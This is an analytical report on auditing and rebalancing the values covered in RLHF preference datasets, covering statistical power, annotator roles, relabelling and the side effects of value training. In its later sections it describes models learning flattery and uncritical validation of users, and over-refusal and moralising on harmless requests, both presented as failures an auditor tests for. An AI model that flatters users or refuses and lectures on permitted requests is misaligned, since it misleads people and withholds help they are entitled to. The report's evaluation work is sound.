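| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Keeping people free from danger | 21% |
| Equality and social justice | 12% |
| A variety of views and cultures | 10% |

The published counts add up to 4,161 favourable mentions, of which 173, or 4.2%, concern equality and social justice. The share in HH-RLHF is 3.12%, or 0.75 times as large. This ratio doesn't establish that the dataset has nearly enough, because participants could name several things while the audit gives each exchange one label, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

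But that conclusion would confuse what a conversation is about with how the AI behaves in it. Someone who asks for a fair AI wants every response to be fair, including one about a job advert, rather than one conversation in 25 to be about fairness. Only four of the 1,500 participants made requests that the researchers coded as health, yet health accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages.

It makes more sense to compare the public's wishes with what annotators reward. In most datasets, they reward direct, relevant answers, which fits the public's demand for usefulness and partly fits its demand for truth. Whether they reward fairness is mostly unknown, because few pairs of responses visibly differ on it.

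Members of the public also disagree with one another. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted citations from reliable sources, some wanted every side of an argument and some wanted unpopular views that they thought models suppress. On whether a model should seem human, 131 participants were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed feelings. There were 106 requests for guardrails and 38 objections to them. Many people also attached conditions, such as that a model should never sound human unless the user asks it to. No distribution of comparisons across values can satisfy everyone, and a single reward model will tend to average their wishes.

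The survey is a fairly rough guide to public opinion. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers whose answers averaged 40 words, so they probably wrote whatever came to mind first. A participant who didn't mention justice may have taken it for granted. Two human coders reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Acting well in rare, serious cases

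Frequency is a poor guide to importance when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Personal advice may be only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations, but The Nightly also reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots because of the potential for harm. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. A wrong answer to one of these messages could do far more damage than a poor recipe.

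The earlier rule can take this into account. If $s_k$ is the average cost of a bad answer on topic $k$, the developer should minimize $\sum_k u_k s_k / n_k$, which gives

$$n_k \propto \sqrt{u_k\, s_k}$$

A topic that makes up 2% of requests, and on which mistakes are 49 times as serious as elsewhere, should then get half of the comparisons instead of 12.5%.

Anthropic did something similar when it devoted 27% of HH-RLHF to red-teaming. *Values in the Wild* reports that Claude strongly resisted a user's values in only 3.0% of the conversations analysed, mostly when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. Although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, red-teaming is clearly much more common in the dataset than in ordinary use. This oversampling is sensible when judged by stakes, but it covers only cases where the danger is that the model will help, not those where it might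 fail a patient with alarming symptoms or a tenant with a week to answer an eviction notice.

Someone has to choose the costs, and there is no neutral way to decide how many dull recipes are as bad as one careless reply to a person in crisis. An auditor could pick numbers that justify almost any distribution. The square root makes the result somewhat less sensitive to that choice. If mistakes on the rare topic were 10 times as costly instead of 49, its share would fall from 50% to 31%, which is still far more than 2%. An auditor who can't defend one number can report results for a range of costs.

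Collecting more comparisons may also be the wrong remedy. A company might handle emergencies better with a fixed rule, a separate filter or a referral to a person. If a chatbot encourages someone's harmful beliefs, the cause could be a reward for flattery in training rather than a shortage of examples about well-being.

### When a skew is a defect

The verdict also depends on why the developer uses annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, annotators give the designers new information about the facts or about what a community believes. In the authority role, annotators form a kind of "mini-legislature" whose decisions count because they represent the public, even when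 the designers disagree.

Coyne is mainly concerned with how developers choose, instruct and check annotators. But the roles also help to judge a skew in subject matter:

| Role of the annotators | The skew is a design choice if | The skew is a defect if |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It follows the developer's priorities | The developer has rules on subjects that the comparisons leave out |
| Evidence about facts | The developer has better sources on the missing subject | Annotators know things about it that the developer doesn't |
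| Evidence about a community's views | Nobody uses the data to settle what the community thinks about the missing subject | The developer claims to know those views but has hardly asked |
| Authority | Representatives of the public helped to set the agenda | The developer kept contested subjects off the agenda |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Given that goal, the small share of moral questions in its data is a problem only if OpenAI wanted the model to handle such questions and had no other way to teach it.

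HH-RLHF mostly fits the evidence role, since Anthropic hoped that varied workers would supply the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne argues that a wide range of annotators matters more than a proportional sample for evidence about harm, because people in different situations notice different harms. A few dozen workers wrote and judged most of HH-RLHF, which would be a weakness even if its topics were balanced.

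Community Alignment shows how a topic skew can matter under the other roles. It told annotators to follow their own opinions, which suggests that the researchers wanted evidence about preferences or perhaps a form of public authority. But their prepared prompts avoided politics and human rights. Coyne considers political controversy the clearest case for authority, so if the researchers wanted public authority, they left out some of the questions on which public input would matter most.

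A single developer can need all three roles. Coyne would let companies decide a model's tone, ask knowledgeable people about the dose of a medicine, consult a community about what is offensive and seek representative input on political controversies. Questions about justice fall into more than one of these categories. For example, whether the law forbids hitting a dog is a question of fact, but reasonable people disagree about how to divide an inheritance. A single percentage for justice therefore combines questions that should go to different people, and an auditor should separate them before deciding that any are missing.

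Developers often don't state what role their annotators play. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose judgment. Coyne also warns that a company may present its annotators as independent while selecting them for agreement with its staff. This appears to shift responsibility to the annotators but leaves the company in control. An auditor should check how the company chose and corrected its annotators before accepting its account of their role.

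### Whether there are too few examples to learn from

Obi and colleagues argue that the values in a dataset shape what a model can do, so a model may be unable to handle situations that call for empathy or democratic reasoning if those values are scarce in its data. This argument doesn't depend on an ideal share for each value. They accept that an imbalance need not harm performance in every use. They are most concerned about models for professional settings, such as medicine and law enforcement, and models meant for children. They propose that such models should meet thresholds for the relevant values before release, but don't say what the thresholds should be.

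Their strongest claim is that, at the shares they found, capturing the full variety of preferences about justice is "virtually impossible". Percentages alone can't establish this, because learning depends on the number of examples. The classifier's share of 1.76% in HH-RLHF is about 2,980 of 169,352 comparisons, while the 0.04% in WebGPT Comparisons is about 8 of 19,578 items.

The simplest thing to learn from $n$ comparisons is how often one kind of response beats another. If the true win rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

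$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest when $p$ is 50%. The table uses that value and shows the effect of dividing the HH-RLHF comparisons evenly among ten kinds of justice question and then among five settings, such as work, housing and medicine. The last row assumes the two responses differ on justice in only a tenth of pairs.

| Comparisons available | Number | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
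|---|---|---|---|
| All justice in WebGPT Comparisons | 8 | 17.7 | ±35 |
| All justice in HH-RLHF | 2,980 | 0.9 | ±1.8 |
| One of ten kinds of question | 298 | 2.9 | ±5.7 |
| That kind in one of five settings | 60 | 6.5 | ±13 |
| Pairs in that group that differ on justice | 6 | 20.4 | ±40 |

For WebGPT Comparisons, Obi and colleagues are clearly right. Even if one kind of response won seven of the eight comparisons, the result would not be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven 7% of the time.

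For HH-RLHF, their claim is too strong as a statement about justice in general. Nearly 3,000 comparisons are enough to detect a weak overall preference, and the hand-labelled share implies that HH-RLHF has even more justice comparisons, around 5,300. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that raised social justice and related themes won about 47% of the time, and about 1,540 comparisons would reduce the margin of error to 2.5 points.

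These calculations treat every comparison as independent, which understates the standard error. A typical HH-RLHF conversation supplied about four comparisons, all from the same worker and on the same subject. If the labels within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,980 comparisons would carry as much information as about 1,190 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to 1.4 points, which is still small.

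The claim is much more plausible as a claim about the *variety* of preferences about justice, which is what Obi and colleagues intended. Their justice category covers privacy, freedom, dignity, fairness, the treatment of animals and making amends for past wrongs, and annotators may want different things in each. The lower rows of the table show how quickly a respectable total shrinks when it is divided.

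More examples of one kind of request can't make up for missing examples of another. Suppose 95% of the justice comparisons concern requests to harm someone, where a refusal beats a helpful reply 90% of the time. The other 5% come from people who want help with an injustice, such as a tenant facing eviction, and there a refusal wins only 20% of the time. Overall, refusals win 86.5% of the time, and with 2,980 comparisons the standard error is only 0.6 points. But that average is badly misleading for the tenant, and only about 149 of the comparisons would show what people want in the tenant's situation. Collecting ten times as much data with the same mix would reduce the standard error but leave the average just as misleading. An auditor should therefore report how many distinct situations the justice comparisons cover, how many people wrote them, and how many seek help instead of inviting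 a refusal.

By the same reasoning, no one can expect a dataset to cover every value well. Three quarters of the 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild* appeared less than 0.04% of the time. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF with the same mix, each of them would have fewer than 68 comparisons. The taxonomy includes patient autonomy and filial piety, and a developer can't collect thousands of comparisons for every value that specific. For most such values, a model has to rely on what it learned from related comparisons, supervised fine-tuning and pretraining.

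Counting examples can therefore show where a model needs testing, but it can't establish that the model is unfit for a hospital or a school. If a dataset has eight comparisons about justice, or several thousand that nearly all invite a refusal, a developer planning to use the model in medicine should test it on cases about consent, confidentiality and the fair use of scarce treatment. Obi and colleagues' thresholds make more sense as pass marks on tests like these than as minimum shares of the training data.

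## Changing a collection to cover neglected values

A developer whose model fails such a test can collect new comparisons or rework the old ones. The best remedy depends on whether the data lacks prompts that bring up the value, responses that differ on it, or labels that favour it. Any of these changes may also affect how the model handles other values, and three studies from 2026 measured these side effects.

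### Quotas for prompts

If a dataset has too few prompts about justice, the developer can set a minimum number and keep collecting until the dataset reaches it. Random collection is a slow way to get there. The audit's classifier put 1.76% of HH-RLHF under justice, and at that rate the number of random comparisons needed to find 1,000 about justice is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.0176} \approx 57{,}000$$

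At the hand-labelled share of 3.12%, it would take about 32,000. At the 0.04% in WebGPT Comparisons, it would take 2.5 million.

Targeting prompts about justice greatly reduces these numbers. A developer can run a classifier over existing prompts and pay for labels only on those it flags, or ask people to write prompts about justice. The table assumes that the classifier finds 90% of the justice prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, that 80% of the prompts written on request concern justice, and that the two responses differ on justice in 10% of pairs.

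| Source of the prompts | Labels needed for 1,000 comparisons about justice | Labels needed for 1,000 in which the responses differ on justice |
|---|---|---|
| Random collection | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| Screening a stock of prompts | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Asking people to write them | 1,250 | 12,500 |

At $1.50 per label, the comparisons in the first column cost from about $85,000 down to $1,900. But random comparisons also cover other topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so a developer who needs 57,000 general comparisons anyway gets the thousand on justice at no extra cost. The second column better indicates what a model can learn. Negatively correlated sampling could lower all three figures in that column, so it makes sense to combine it with a quota.

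Both kinds of targeting distort the data. Screening favours prompts that a classifier recognises easily, such as a request to buy a slave, over harder ones, such as a question about who should work on a public holiday. People told to write about justice will probably choose openly political subjects, or whatever examples the instruction gives, as PRISM participants seem to have done. They may also judge the answers differently because they know what the developer is looking for. One precaution is to have other people judge the responses, with the targeted prompts mixed among ordinary ones.

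A single quota for justice is also easy to fill with near-duplicates. The developer could divide the 1,000 comparisons among ten situations, limit how many any one person writes, and require that most come from users who want help with an injustice. With 100 comparisons per situation, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference but not a mild one. Finding varied writers also costs money, and Coyne partly blames the high cost of annotation for the shortage of diverse datasets.

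The developer should record which comparisons were collected to meet the quota. Otherwise, a later auditor could mistake the new share of comparisons about justice for evidence of how often people ask about it.

### Separate questions for annotators

Adding more prompts won't help if the labels don't record what annotators think. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that an ordinary comparison of two responses doesn't show whether an annotator's choice reflects their personal preference or their view of the public good. Annotators also can't use it to express a preference about something that neither response contains.

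A developer can address the first of these problems by asking several questions about each pair. Suppose an annotator compares two draft letters to a tenant who is late with the rent. They could say which letter is clearer, which treats the tenant more fairly, and which they would choose overall. If they choose the clearer letter but think the other is fairer, a single label would record only their choice. Separate questions also let the developer ask different people about different things, which fits Coyne's argument about annotators' roles.

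A "no difference" option would be especially useful. If annotators choose it for fairness in 90% of pairs, the developer knows the responses are too similar and that more labels of the same kind would waste money.

The extra questions take time, and asking about fairness makes people think about it more than they otherwise would. Someone must also decide how to combine the answers. Suppose the clearer letter scores 1 point higher for usefulness, the other scores 2 points higher for fairness, and the two weights add up to 1. The fairer letter then gets the higher total only if fairness has a weight of more than a third. Annotators' separate answers can't determine that weight, although their overall choices give some evidence about it. UltraFeedback has separate scores for four qualities, but fairness isn't one of them, so this method still depends on the developer asking about the neglected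 value.

### Extracting comparisons from existing data

Searching public datasets is much cheaper than collecting new labels. Arora and colleagues used the comparisons they had counted for each of their 15 values as training sets. If annotators had rejected the response that expressed the value, the researchers reversed the label, so that the response expressing the value was always marked as preferred.

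Annotators were nearly evenly split on justice, choosing the response that expressed it in 1,859 of 3,590 comparisons (52%). The researchers reversed their choices in the rest. The 52% figure doesn't adjust for the length of the responses or for how good they were otherwise.

Reversing 48% of the labels discards a lot of human judgment. Some of the rejected responses were probably inaccurate, or brought up justice when the user had asked about something else, as happened with sustainability in Community Alignment. A model trained on the reversed labels could learn to give similar responses. A more cautious developer could keep only the 1,859 comparisons in which the annotators agreed with the target, or read the others before reversing their labels.

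Liu, Bhatia and colleagues ran a larger search, labelling 334,610 comparisons for 66 values taken from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, WildFeedback and Community Alignment. For each value, a Qwen model estimated the probability that a judge committed to that value would choose response A, response B or neither. They counted a comparison as relevant to a value if the probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5.

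By this test, 82% of the comparisons were relevant to at least one value. This is consistent with the finding that civic values are rare, because many of the 66 values concern how to answer, such as avoiding padding or unnecessary caveats. None is simply justice, though the closest include consideration for third parties and distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate power. A search also can't find situations that nobody wrote about, so it would do little to fix a shortage of tenants' questions.

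### Relabelling harmful comparisons

Sometimes the data contains the right prompts and responses, but the labels mark the wrong response as preferred. Movva and colleagues tested a remedy for this on LMArena, where voters often prefer a response that complies with a toxic request over one that refuses. Their method had already found a feature that is strongest in such pairs, so they ranked the comparisons by this feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked ones.

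They then trained separate reward models, each with 3 billion parameters, on the original data and on each altered version, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. On the safety questions, where random guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Accuracy on the other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

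This is a large effect for an intervention that takes little work, and it shows that an auditor can trace a fault in a reward model to particular comparisons. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't use it to train a chatbot. The same swaps also moved 16 of 30 models on LMArena's leaderboard by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

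Relabelling replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's, which is easier to defend for instructions on committing a crime than for a contested question about justice. It also works only if the rejected response is worth imitating. If both responses are bad, the developer should drop the comparison or write a better answer.

### Adding a small targeted dataset

If a collection has almost no examples to extract or relabel, the developer can write new ones. Obi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned language models on a dataset designed around chosen values. The models followed those values better and produced less toxic text, without losing performance.

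Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used a modern version of this approach for supervised fine-tuning. For each of their 66 values, a language model listed 100 relevant subject areas, wrote prompts in each, and answered them under instructions to put that value above everything else. After filtering, each value had 5,000 examples. This included the 17 values with too few suitable comparisons in the public datasets, so synthetic data can cover values that are scarce in existing data.

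The instruction to put one value first is a weakness if the aim is a well-rounded assistant. The examples favor that value in every conflict, so a model can't learn from them when to favor another. They also reflect only one model's interpretation of the value. For justice, a developer could add examples in which it is irrelevant or another concern outweighs it, and have people from the affected groups check the original examples.

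It is hard to say how many examples are enough. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, justice appeared in about 50% of responses after training on 3,590 comparisons, while curiosity appeared in only 14% after training on 15,758. But the test prompts asked for essays, poems and other texts on 212 political issues, where justice is a natural subject. The models also had a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, to express the value. The table separates the two influences for three models that had already been through full post-training, and shows how often a response expressed the target value, averaged across the 15 values.

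| Model | Unchanged | System prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The system prompt produced most of the change in these finished models. Training alone did more for base models, raising the average from under 2% to between 5% and 11%. This training changed only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might do more. A developer should still try a written instruction before paying for a new dataset, although the instruction works only when it is in the prompt.

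### Side effects on other values

Training a model to express justice also changes it in other ways. Arora and colleagues found that their justice models also expressed more fairness and equality. They then gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models trained for most of the positive values, such as empathy and honesty, refused more often than before, while those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

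Models steered toward any of the values, including justice, became more empathetic in tone and more inclined to validate what the user said. Arora and colleagues cite research linking such flattery to overconfidence and less willingness to behave prosocially, so trying to add prosocial values could partly work against its own aim. However, they measured refusals and validation in models that had both the training and the system prompt. Since the prompt accounted for most of the change in finished models, these side effects may come more from the prompt than from the comparisons used in training.

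Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, asked whether values change independently of one another. They built a dataset of 29,568 items, each combining an everyday scenario, a value and an action that either expresses or suppresses the value. Four models gave ratings from 1 to 5 before and after an attempt to strengthen security or weaken power, stimulation or hedonism. The researchers grouped the results into Schwartz's ten values, calculated the correlation between the shifts in every pair of values, and summarized the table of correlations $R$ in one number:

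$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, so a higher result means that the values moved together more.

They found that similar progress on the target could come with different amounts of joint movement. When they used DPO to weaken the value of power in a small Qwen model, an earlier saved copy had moved 0.120 towards the target with an nVAT of 0.126, while the final copy had moved only 0.109 with an nVAT of 0.158. Stopping at the earlier copy would have given more progress on the target with less joint movement.

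The practical importance of this is unclear. Under the published formula, nVAT can't be below 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself. The researchers presumably left those correlations out, in which case an nVAT of 0.126 implies a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two different values. They also write that SFT made more progress than DPO, but in their table the best SFT result is 0.029 and the best DPO result is 0.125. It also isn't necessarily bad for values to move together. If training for justice also made a model kinder, nVAT could rise, and most developers would be pleased.

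Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured the size and direction of the changes. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using DPO for 49 values and SFT for all 66, and tested them in 11,188 scenarios that set two values against each other. If a model follows a value at a rate of $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

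A result of 0.5 means training closed half of the gap to perfect adherence, and −1 means the model stopped following the value altogether.

The average effect on the trained value ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. In the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, it was 0.33, while the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half the intended effect.

The similarity between two values' definitions barely helps predict which other values will move, with a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing the model's internal activity when it followed or violated each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left a lot unexplained.

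A trial on a smaller model may be the most practical way to find side effects in advance. With DPO, the pattern of effects in the small and large versions of each model family had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation between DPO and SFT was weaker, at 0.58 to 0.69, so the trial should use the training method the developer plans to use for the full model.

The combination of values also seems to matter. The researchers trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted an earlier reply into the conversation that violated one of them. Models whose six values had more similar internal representations were more likely to return to their trained values (a correlation of 0.43). Adding a neglected value whose representation is unlike the others could make a model less likely to recover in this way, although the researchers didn't test that directly.

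### Signs that the change has failed

An unchanged value gap is the earliest warning, because an auditor can measure it before any training. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 comparisons about justice, but the responses differ on justice in only 100 of them, and annotators choose each side 50 times. Justice now makes up a larger share of the dataset, but the labels show no overall preference for a model to learn. The even split may reflect real disagreement, or it may hide opposite preferences in different situations, so the auditor should break the results down by situation before asking for more data.

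A rise in refusals after training can look like greater concern for justice, so an auditor should report refusals of requests to harm someone separately from refusals of requests for help with an injustice. The second group should include questions that only sound dangerous, such as when someone asks how a landlord might harass a tenant because they want to recognise the signs. A good standard for these cases is to help with low-risk requests without refusing or adding needless warnings, which is one of the values that Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested.

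Agreeable answers are harder to spot because they sound caring. One test is to describe the same dispute to the model twice, once as the tenant and once as the landlord. The two answers should agree on the law and on who is in the right, though their tone and practical advice may differ. If the model has only learned to validate the user, each answer will treat the user as the wronged party.

The auditor can test for preachiness by giving the old and new models a few hundred prompts that have nothing to do with justice, such as requests for an outfit or a dinner idea, and counting how often each one moralises. If the new model brings up labour conditions when asked for a dinner idea, it has learned to mention justice whether or not it is relevant.
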